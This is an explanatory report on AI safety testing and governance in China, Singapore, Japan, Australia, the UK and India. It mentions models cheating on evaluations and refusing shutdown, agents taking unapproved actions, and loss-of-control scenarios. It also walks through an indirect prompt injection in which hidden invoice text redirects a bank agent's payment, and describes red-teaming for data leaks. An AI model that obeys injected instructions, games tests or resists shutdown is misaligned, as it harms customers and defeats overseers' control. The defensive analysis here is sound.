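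In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models used to write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding, reports that CAICT leaves the models' names out of most of its results. For example, CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, but did not say which model. A hospital choosing between Chinese models could not tell from this result which one to avoid.

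Some results for named models are more useful. In a joint test with the fintech company Ant Group, CAICT examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as well as its answers. It found that 6% of the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which a tester who read only the answers could have missed.

CAICT works with an industry alliance to attract participants. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July. It would then issue certificates and publish results. The new tests also cover AI on smartphones and how much code an AI system can write on its own. Registration makes cooperation easier, but a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. Concordia AI chooses which developers to cover, so its results are a better guide to the weakest models.

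### What English-language tests miss

None of these scores would have revealed the problem with the word that means both a tight chest and indigestion. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has tried to find failures of that kind by recruiting people who know the languages and cultures involved. It ran its first red-teaming challenge in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American organisation that audits AI systems. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that the exercise was joint because no single party can test across so many languages and cultures.

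More than 350 people from nine countries tried to make four large language models produce biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Part of the challenge took place in Singapore over three days in early November. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the countries included China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and the six Japanese participants included university researchers and staff of Japan's AI safety institute.

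The participants wrote in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers. Some of these failures were in English, so translating an American test into Malay would not be enough. Testers also have to recognise local stereotypes, which may look harmless to people who have never lived with them.

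IMDA chose a different subject for the second challenge, in January 2026. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Applications are what people use, and they combine a model with the instructions, data and filters that a company has added. The hospital's chatbot is an application, so a good score for its underlying American model would not cover what the local firm added. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that what works in English does not always work in regional languages.

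These exercises are good at finding failures but poor at measuring how common they are. Participants tried to break the system using approaches they invented, so their success rate doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. A different group might also find different faults. Testers can avoid this problem by turning the successful prompts into a fixed set and running it on every new model. Neither challenge covered medical advice, so the case for testing a triage chatbot in the patients' own language rests on analogy. The analogy is strong, because a model that misreads local usage on one subject may well misread it on another.

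### How an American index grades Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies rather than models. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and then averaged the domains.

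| Company | Home country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US parent) | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
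| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

One objection to the index is that it rewards companies for what they choose to publish. American companies write their own safety frameworks and sign voluntary pledges. Chinese companies do less of this, partly because the state already tells them what to do, so an index built on voluntary disclosure may give them too little credit for obeying the law. Some indicators are especially open to this objection. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Another gives credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence.

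The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged the problem in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed in the summer edition, which included a caveat about the norms behind those grades. In the winter edition, reviewers praised Chinese practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

The 2026 edition keeps a section that helps reviewers interpret the Chinese evidence. It sorts Chinese rules into five groups, from binding national laws to drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much pressure each puts on companies. Voluntary technical standards, for instance, carry no penalties themselves, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. Each domain also has a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep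 their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards, and leaves that judgement to the reviewers. Only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China.

The reviewers do seem to have given credit for the law. In its advice to all three Chinese companies, the institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. Even so, after the winter edition Z.ai fell from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-.

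The domain grades only partly support the objection. All three Chinese companies scored higher on information sharing than overall, so dropping that domain would lower their totals. Their worst results include risk assessment, where reviewers look for evidence that a company has tested its models for dangerous abilities. Chinese law could not have helped much there, because no binding national rule explicitly addressed frontier risks when the institute collected its evidence. But a company that tests for dangerous abilities and keeps the results private would also get an F. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety.

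The current harms domain depends least on what companies publish about themselves, because it includes four sets of safety tests run on the models. In this domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. This suggests that the overall scores exaggerate the gap between the leading American and Chinese companies. But press coverage can skew this domain, as it does the country indices, because American companies lost marks for lawsuits and press investigations that may be rarer in China.

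Events since the first edition have also made voluntary promises look less valuable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place. A legal duty to label content or report an incident is much harder to escape than a pledge, which a company can quickly withdraw.

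## What do voluntary national guidelines ask organisations to do, and do organisations follow them?

Most national guidelines on AI are voluntary, like the companies' pledges, but they are more detailed and also cover organisations that use AI but don't develop it. Singapore, Japan, Australia, the UK and India have published guidelines that a hospital or bank can apply to an AI system it has bought.

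Suppose a bank lets an AI agent read customers' balances, pay their bills and move their money. A software firm built the agent on an American company's model. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent acts, checks the results and changes course when things go wrong, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. A customer asks the agent to pay her plumber's invoice, which contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different account. The agent follows them and she loses $4,000. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

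### The current versions

Singapore has two main texts. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, covers nine subjects, including data, testing and incident reporting. IMDA wrote the second, which is the only one of the five countries' main texts devoted to AI agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The current version, 1.5, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. It incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

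Two Japanese ministries published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The OECD lists the guidelines as non-binding. *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business* (Minoda, 2026) explains that the main text contains principles for developers, providers and business users, and that nine appendices give practical examples. Japan AISI has added two technical guides, one on what to evaluate and one on red-teaming.

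Australia's current guideline is the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). It replaced the ten guardrails of the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard with six practices and extended the advice to developers. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Organisations can choose between a short version and a longer one with detailed steps.

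The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and covers only security. The government planned from the start to turn it into an international standard. In December 2025 ETSI, a standards body based in France, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which builds on the code. The government promised to update the code to match, and techUK expected this to happen soon in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). The January 2025 text still appears to be current.

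India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 contain seven principles adapted from a central bank committee's report on AI in finance. Much of the document consists of recommendations to the government, such as to set up a national incident database, and the advice to companies is short.

| Country | Testing | Human approval | Records and monitoring | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Whole tasks, use of tools and response to errors, over many runs | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments | Logs that nobody can delete, alerts and a way to stop the agent | A human contact, but no rule on compensation |
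| Japan | Ten evaluation topics and a red-teaming method | Human judgement where AI alone might decide unfairly | Logs and regular review | A contact for complaints and a plan for handling harm |
| Australia | Tests before use, plus evidence from the supplier | People able to step in and override | A register of AI systems and monitoring after launch | A way to raise concerns and challenge outcomes |
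| UK | Security tests before release and before use | Systems designed for human oversight, but no list of actions | Audit trail, logs and checks for unusual behaviour | Help after a security incident, but silent on other errors |
| India | No set method | Human oversight, but no list of actions | Transparency reports, but no detailed rules on logs | A complaints channel that responds within a reasonable time |

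### Testing the agent before launch

IMDA gives the most detailed advice on testing an agent. The bank would check whether the agent finishes the whole task, follows the bank's policies, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. Checking only the final answer could miss a dangerous step. Small errors also add up. If paying an invoice takes ten steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete only about 90% of payments without a mistake.

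Agents don't behave the same way every time, so IMDA recommends repeating the tests with varied data and small changes in wording. The test system should resemble the real one as closely as possible without letting the agent move real money too early.

In one of the framework's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, to see whether staff could extract information they were not authorised to see. The testers used seven accounts and four business areas. They logged in as restricted users, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas that were off limits, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The same test would suit the bank well, with customers in place of staff.

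For the plumber's invoice, the bank's engineers would use taint tracing. They would map every route by which untrusted material, such as the text of an invoice, can reach the part of the system that makes payments. When Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer and browser, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. In another trial, agents filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the form didn't need.

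The UK code also addresses this attack, indirect prompt injection, which the government named as one reason AI needs its own security code. Under the code, developers and the organisations running the systems should test security before release and use. But the bank could follow the code fully and still have an agent that misreads genuine invoices, because the code is not meant to test ordinary accuracy.

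Japan AISI's evaluation guide is broader, with ten topics that include fairness, privacy, robustness and misinformation as well as security. The institute's red-teaming guide explains how to plan attacks based on how an organisation uses a system, carry them out and use the results to make improvements. Australia's guidance is useful to a bank that bought its agent, because it advises buyers to get evidence of testing from the supplier and then test the system for their own purpose. India's guidelines let organisations choose their own tests.

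### Which actions need a person's approval

IMDA accepts that constant human oversight is impractical at scale. If staff at a bank had to approve everything its agent did, the bank would lose most of the reason for having one. IMDA recommends requiring approval at important points, especially before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and gives payments as an example. Customers could also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

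Suppose the agent makes 20,000 payments a day and one employee can properly check 200. Checking every payment would take 100 employees. If the bank checks only large payments and payments to new recipients, and these make up 3% of the total, three employees could check all 600. The $4,000 payment would be among them because the account was new. A thief who asked for $40 through an account the customer had paid before might not be caught by this check.

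Approval also fails if staff stop paying attention. After seeing hundreds of correct requests, they may begin to approve them without checking, which IMDA calls automation bias. IMDA recommends tracking how often staff reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may mean that staff aren't checking closely or that the agent makes few mistakes. The bank could find out which by adding a few deliberately incorrect requests to the queue and counting how many of them the staff catch.

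IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions. If the bank tells the agent in a prompt never to send more than $1,000, hidden text in an invoice might still cause it to send more. The limit holds if the payment system rejects larger transfers. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses this approach for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside that limit. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, so it cannot leak them.

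OCBC, a real bank in the framework, is more cautious than the invented one. Its private banking arm uses agents to read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where the customers' wealth came from. The agents cannot start work on their own or make decisions, and staff approve the final result. This example shows that a bank can keep an agent within narrow limits, but it offers little guidance on how to supervise one that moves money.

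None of the other countries' texts has a list of agent actions as specific as Singapore's, so a bank in London or Sydney would have to draw up its own list to decide where to place the checks. Under Australia's guidance, people must be able to intervene in what an AI system does. Japan's guidelines advise organisations to consider human judgement so that AI alone does not make unfair decisions. The UK code supports designs that let people oversee a system.

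### Records, monitoring and redress

When a customer complains about a bank's AI agent, the bank first has to find out what happened. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own digital identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. The records should show whether the agent was acting for itself or for a particular customer, and customers shouldn't be able to give the agent more access than they have themselves. The bank should log the agent's actions and prevent anyone from deleting records of failures. It should also set alerts for events such as repeated attempts to use a forbidden tool, and decide in advance which alerts will stop the agent.

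The UK code also covers logs that help investigators, an audit trail of how developers built and changed the system, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. An Australian bank would also keep a register of its AI systems, which helps managers find the agent but not work out why it made a particular payment. India's guidelines encourage companies to publish reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India. Customers might learn about the risks of agents in general from such a report, but the customer needs the log to understand a particular payment.

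No guideline entitles her to the $4,000. IMDA asks organisations to name a human contact whom customers can reach if an agent malfunctions or if they dispute its decision. Singapore's 2024 framework discusses insurance and developers' promises to cover certain losses, but only as ideas for the industry to develop. India's guidelines ask companies to set up a channel for reporting harm and to respond within a reasonable time. The Australian guidance also covers ways to challenge an outcome. The UK code asks organisations to help affected users after a security incident, which would cover the hidden instruction but perhaps not an ordinary mistake by the agent.

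Whether she gets her money back will depend on banking law, consumer law and her contract, which apply even though the guideline is voluntary. The longer version of the National AI Centre's guidance lists general laws that may apply to AI harms, and India's approach also relies heavily on existing law.

### When the bank's agent meets other agents

All these precautions are easier to take when one organisation controls the whole system. The plumber may soon have an agent that writes invoices and chases late payments, and the bank would not be able to test that agent or read its logs.

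An organisation's AI agents may interact with agents that belong to partners, customers, suppliers or unknown parties, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The Australian government paid Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research body in Sydney, to study the risks of these multi-agent systems. The Australian AI Safety Institute released the study on 10 August 2026 as its first publication. The study maps selected risks and controls and identifies who can act on each one, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

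The bank can limit what its own agent pays and reject instructions from outsiders. Only the plumber can limit what his agent sends, and only the model's developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions better. If each assumes that another has dealt with the problem, nobody will. The study's analytical framework can help organisations divide up the work, but the study does not measure how often such failures occur.

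Gradient Institute's earlier study, published in July 2025, looked at several agents working under one organisation's control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) reports that the researchers identified six ways such groups can fail:

- One agent's mistake spreads to the agents that rely on its work.
- Agents misunderstand each other's messages.
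- Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses and fail together.
- Agents agree with each other when one of them ought to object.
- An agent wrongly assumes that another knows what it knows.
- Agents with different goals work against each other.

If the bank used a second agent to check payments, these failures could make the check less useful than it looks, because an agent built on the same model might be misled by the same hidden text. So a bank should test the two agents together and consider using a different model, or a simple fixed rule, for the checker.

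IMDA cites the 2025 study and gives similar examples, such as a customer service agent that offers refunds while another agent blocks them. It also warns that testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with financial companies to publish a white paper proposing safeguards that apply while agents carry out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

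### What Australian organisations do

The best evidence on whether organisations follow voluntary guidance comes from Australia. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant has produced four editions of its Responsible AI Index, which measures organisations rather than countries. The National AI Centre sponsored the latest edition. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people who make decisions about developing or using AI in their organisations. It asked about practices that correspond to the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and turned the answers into a score.

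The previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), covered 38 practices and found that the average organisation had adopted 12 of them. The highest-scoring group averaged 28. When the government announced the results, it said that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were.

The 2025 survey found a similar gap. Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) reports that only 23% of organisations had fully implemented human oversight, although 58% had described themselves more favourably. Human oversight is one of the most important practices on the list for an AI agent with access to bank accounts.

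The figures compare organisations' general opinions of themselves with their later answers to questions about particular practices. Nobody checks those answers against logs or asks for an example of a refused approval. Some respondents will probably overstate specific practices too, so the true gap could be wider. The sample also includes only organisations with someone in charge of AI decisions, which leaves out businesses whose staff use AI tools without any plan.

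The survey is only weak evidence of progress. Fifth Quadrant reports a 4% rise in organisations reaching the top level, "Leading". If this means four percentage points, the margin of error on the change is about as large, assuming that about a tenth of organisations are at that level and that both surveys had around 400 respondents. Fifth Quadrant also updated the index between the two editions, which makes them harder to compare.

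The survey also cannot show that the government's standard caused any improvement. An organisation may have introduced human oversight because of a customer, an insurer or an earlier accident. A stronger study would compare organisations that used the standard with similar ones that did not, and inspect their systems.

The 2025 survey came out two months before the current guidance, so it measured organisations against the old guardrails. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports newer results from nearly 250 organisations that used an online version of the index. These organisations chose to assess themselves, so they probably care more about AI safety than the average business does.

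The guidance has at least reached people who might use it. Gradient Institute, which helped to write it, reports that the government's main website for businesses has adopted it as official advice and that public vocational colleges teach it. The institute also says that many organisations have adopted the practices and templates directly, but gives no number, and a business that downloads a template may not change how it works.

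Singapore, Japan, the UK and India seem to have no comparable regular survey of how organisations follow their guidelines. Singapore's case studies show that companies can carry out many of the practices. But the companies volunteered and described their own work, so the case studies cannot show how common the practices are.

### The case for voluntary guidance

The most obvious advantage of voluntary guidelines is that they can be revised quickly. IMDA launched its agent framework in January 2026 and had a revised version ready four months later, after companies pointed out risks that the first version missed, such as those of complex systems with many agents. A parliament could hardly amend a law that quickly, and an early law might have required methods that engineers were about to replace. IMDA itself says that systems for managing digital identity do not yet handle agents well.

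Guidance is also quick and cheap to put in place. Gradient Institute says the Australian text took less than six months to develop. A small company can use the free templates without hiring a lawyer, and the government does not need inspectors. Guidance may be enough for a business that wants to use AI carefully but does not know where to start.

Governments and companies can also make voluntary practices a condition of doing business with them. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that Japan approved new guidelines in June 2026 for how government bodies buy and use generative AI, covering high-risk uses and the role of chief AI officers. A supplier that wants a government contract has a commercial reason to meet them. The bank could do the same by writing the ETSI standard into its contract with the software firm. If the firm broke the contract,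 the bank could refuse to pay or claim damages. This works only when the buyer has enough bargaining power, which a small bank may lack when dealing with a large American developer.

Supporters can add that the benefits of good practice often cover its cost. A bank, for example, has its own reasons to prevent fraud. In the 2025 Australian survey, 30% of organisations reported that responsible AI had made them more efficient. But well-run organisations may be both more efficient and more careful, so the survey can't show that responsible AI caused the efficiency.

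### Where incentives conflict

The case against voluntary guidance is strongest where caution costs the organisation money and someone else bears the harm. For example, a bank that employs three people to approve its AI agent's payments could save their salaries and serve customers faster by removing them, while the occasional loss may fall on a customer who can't prove what went wrong. A rival that skips the checks can also launch its agent sooner. A manager may therefore understand the guidance perfectly and still decide not to follow it.

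Surveys in the US suggest that this happens often. The consultancy EY (2026) reported that companies were introducing autonomous AI faster than they could oversee it. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these companies, 98% had a formal policy on AI governance, but 47% had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline, and 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

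The figure for companies bypassing their rules to meet a deadline is the most telling, because these companies already had rules and better templates would not have helped. The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026), a larger survey of 500 senior leaders at large American and Canadian organisations, also suggests that having rules is not enough. Although 87% had some form of AI governance, only 22% said it worked effectively, and only a third had a clear procedure for reporting a misbehaving AI system to someone who could act.

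Agents seem to make the problem worse. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports a survey by the software company OneTrust, which found that 40% of respondents' organisations encouraged staff to use agents while still developing the controls. Nearly half had seen AI take an unapproved action in the past year. OneTrust sells software for managing such risks and EY sells advice, so both gain from alarming results. The EY and arbitration surveys also covered large North American companies, so a bank in Jakarta or Perth may behave differently.

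In the EY survey, 92% of companies that formally reviewed AI systems before use found problems, and the reviews changed their decisions about deployment. If these findings are accurate, the practices in the guidelines are worth following, but it is difficult to get organisations to follow them when a deadline is close.

Even a legal duty can be met only on paper if nobody checks the result. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led by a team at the University of Sydney found that many statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

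### Guidance backed by a supervisor

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has taken an approach between purely voluntary guidance and binding rules. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence and does not by itself lead to a fine, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is. Because MAS supervises banks year after year, they have more reason to follow its guidelines than a company that has only downloaded a template.

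Under the guidelines, the bank in the invented case could not blame the software firm, because institutions remain accountable for AI that others build or run for them. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that banks must keep an inventory of their AI systems, with details such as approved uses and the people responsible. Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, while systems with a high impact on customers need stricter controls. If a bank cannot reduce the risk of an outside AI service to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

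This approach gives up some of the speed that supporters of voluntary guidance value. MAS opened its consultation in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life, including testing and monitoring, apply from October 2028. A bank that launches an agent this month has almost two years before MAS expects it to meet all of them. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Until then, IMDA's framework is more useful than MAS's guidelines to an engineer deciding which payments to stop.

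Most organisations have no supervisor like MAS. A shop, a recruitment agency or a software firm may never have to explain its AI controls to anyone, and the Australian results suggest that many such organisations will adopt only some of the practices. In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a new regulator and mandatory reporting of AI security breaches, but neither is in place yet.

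## How does China combine guidance, technical standards and incident reporting?

China also uses supervision to give guidance some force, and goes further than Singapore. A standards committee publishes a voluntary framework that lists the risks of AI. The committee also writes technical standards with pass marks, and regulators use those standards to judge whether a company has met a binding rule. A separate regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

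The committee, TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator for AI, data and the internet. China has no general AI law. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's yearly review, the government has issued binding regulations on specific types of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, and supplements these with voluntary standards.

### Three versions of the framework

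TC260 has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), divides risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model that presents falsehoods as facts. Application risks come from how people use AI, for example in cyberattacks or to get help with building weapons. The framework matches these risks with technical countermeasures and gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users.

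Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a third group, derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. It also introduced five levels of risk (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious). According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on what an AI system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A chatbot that sorts patients at one hospital has a sensitive use but a small scale. If 3,000 hospitals adopted the same chatbot for the same task, its risk level would presumably rise.

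TC260 left it to each sector's regulators to adapt these levels. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

The 2024 version already described loss of control, in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, but placed it near the end of its list, under ethical risks. Version 2.0 puts human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

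A developer cannot use a stop button on copies of its model that run on other people's computers, and many Chinese companies release their models' weights. Version 2.0 acknowledges that criminals could adapt open models, but Sheehan and Singer call its countermeasures unsatisfying. For example, Version 2.0 proposes only stronger assessment for security flaws that spread from open models.

TC260 released version 3.0, the current text, on 14 September 2026, and it still classifies risks and matches them with technical and management measures, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change is that AI agents and robots are now listed separately among the application risks, as the South Korean news site OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* explains. An appendix on agents recommends giving each one a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, getting human approval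 for high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. This is close to Singapore's advice for the bank's payment agent. The new version also discusses real cases, including models that cheated on evaluations and refused to shut down.

OhmyNews points out that TC260 counts other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI because they can cut off chip supplies. The 2024 version had a similar entry. For TC260, "safety" therefore covers some industrial policy as well as the prevention of harm.

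### From a framework to a standard

Like NIST's voluntary AI risk framework in the US, the framework has no legal force. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October.

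The order can also be reversed. The main safety standard for chatbots developed from a document that TC260 published in February 2024, seven months before the first framework. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

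The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but one of its stated purposes is to support the official filing and registration of AI services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, providers of services that can influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and filing. A company that ignores the standard may therefore have trouble with the compulsory filing.

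The standard includes these checks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, reviewed by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, reviewed by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
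| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

### How the 90% test works

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a public chatbot for health questions. It first writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and every language the service supports. Eight types concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 types needs at least 50 questions. The other 14 types, which include breaches of privacy, harm to health and inaccurate content, need at least 20 each. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It must update the questions at least once a month.

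The company also writes rules for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and staff mark the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them. This means a company can't get an unsafe model through the test by adding a word filter. At least 900 of 1,000 answers must be free of all 31 risks. A software check must then also show a pass rate of at least 90%.

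The test concentrates on risky subjects, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers is dangerous. But a single average can hide a serious weakness. If the company writes only the minimum 20 questions on inaccurate content, about ten of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. The chatbot could get all ten wrong, including one about chest pain, and lose only one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would prevent this.

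A model that would give acceptable answers to 89% of all possible questions would still pass a single check of 1,000 questions by chance about one time in six. The company also writes its own questions, so it can choose easy ones within each type.

The refusal tests prevent a company from passing with a chatbot that declines every sensitive question. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health, so the chatbot has to discuss political subjects without breaking the content rules.

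DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside universities and state institutes. The companies know what is technically possible, but they have an interest in tests that their own models can pass. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

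### What a provider should do after a failure

TC260 released an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks (MLex, *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*, 2025). After a failure, the provider classifies the incident by category and severity. Severity depends partly on business losses and the importance of the affected service and data. The guide also sets out management and technical measures for the different stages of the response (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*).

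The national standard also requires companies to have a complaints channel with a time limit for handling each case. If the Hangzhou chatbot recommends an antacid to a patient with chest pain, the company may first hear of it through this channel. Under the standard, the company should then deal with the fault promptly and adjust the model, for example by training it further on similar questions. It should also assess the model again after any important update, because a change may create new errors elsewhere.

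The guide is not binding, but it helps providers carry out the Interim Measures, which are. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool for controlling content, while noting that it also covers cyberattacks. Putting harmful content and data leaks under one procedure is practical because a company can use the same team and plan for both.

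The guide provides a foundation for responding to AI emergencies but doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the emergency management system it has developed since the early 2000s, which gives officials a unified framework for responding to disasters. The paper considers catastrophes in which people use AI to build weapons of mass destruction or an AI system escapes its creators' control. An existing chain of command would save time in either case, but officials would still need a way to recognise an AI emergency early.

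### Reporting within hours

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", meaning the owners and administrators of networks and the companies that provide services on them. They also cover foreign companies that operate networks in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

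The measures use four levels of severity: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. An incident affecting the personal information of more than a million citizens is an example of one that reaches the second level. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) gives these deadlines for incidents at that level or above:

| Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What happens if the incident is major or particularly major |
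|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The relevant government department and the police | The department informs the national CAC and public security authorities within 30 minutes |
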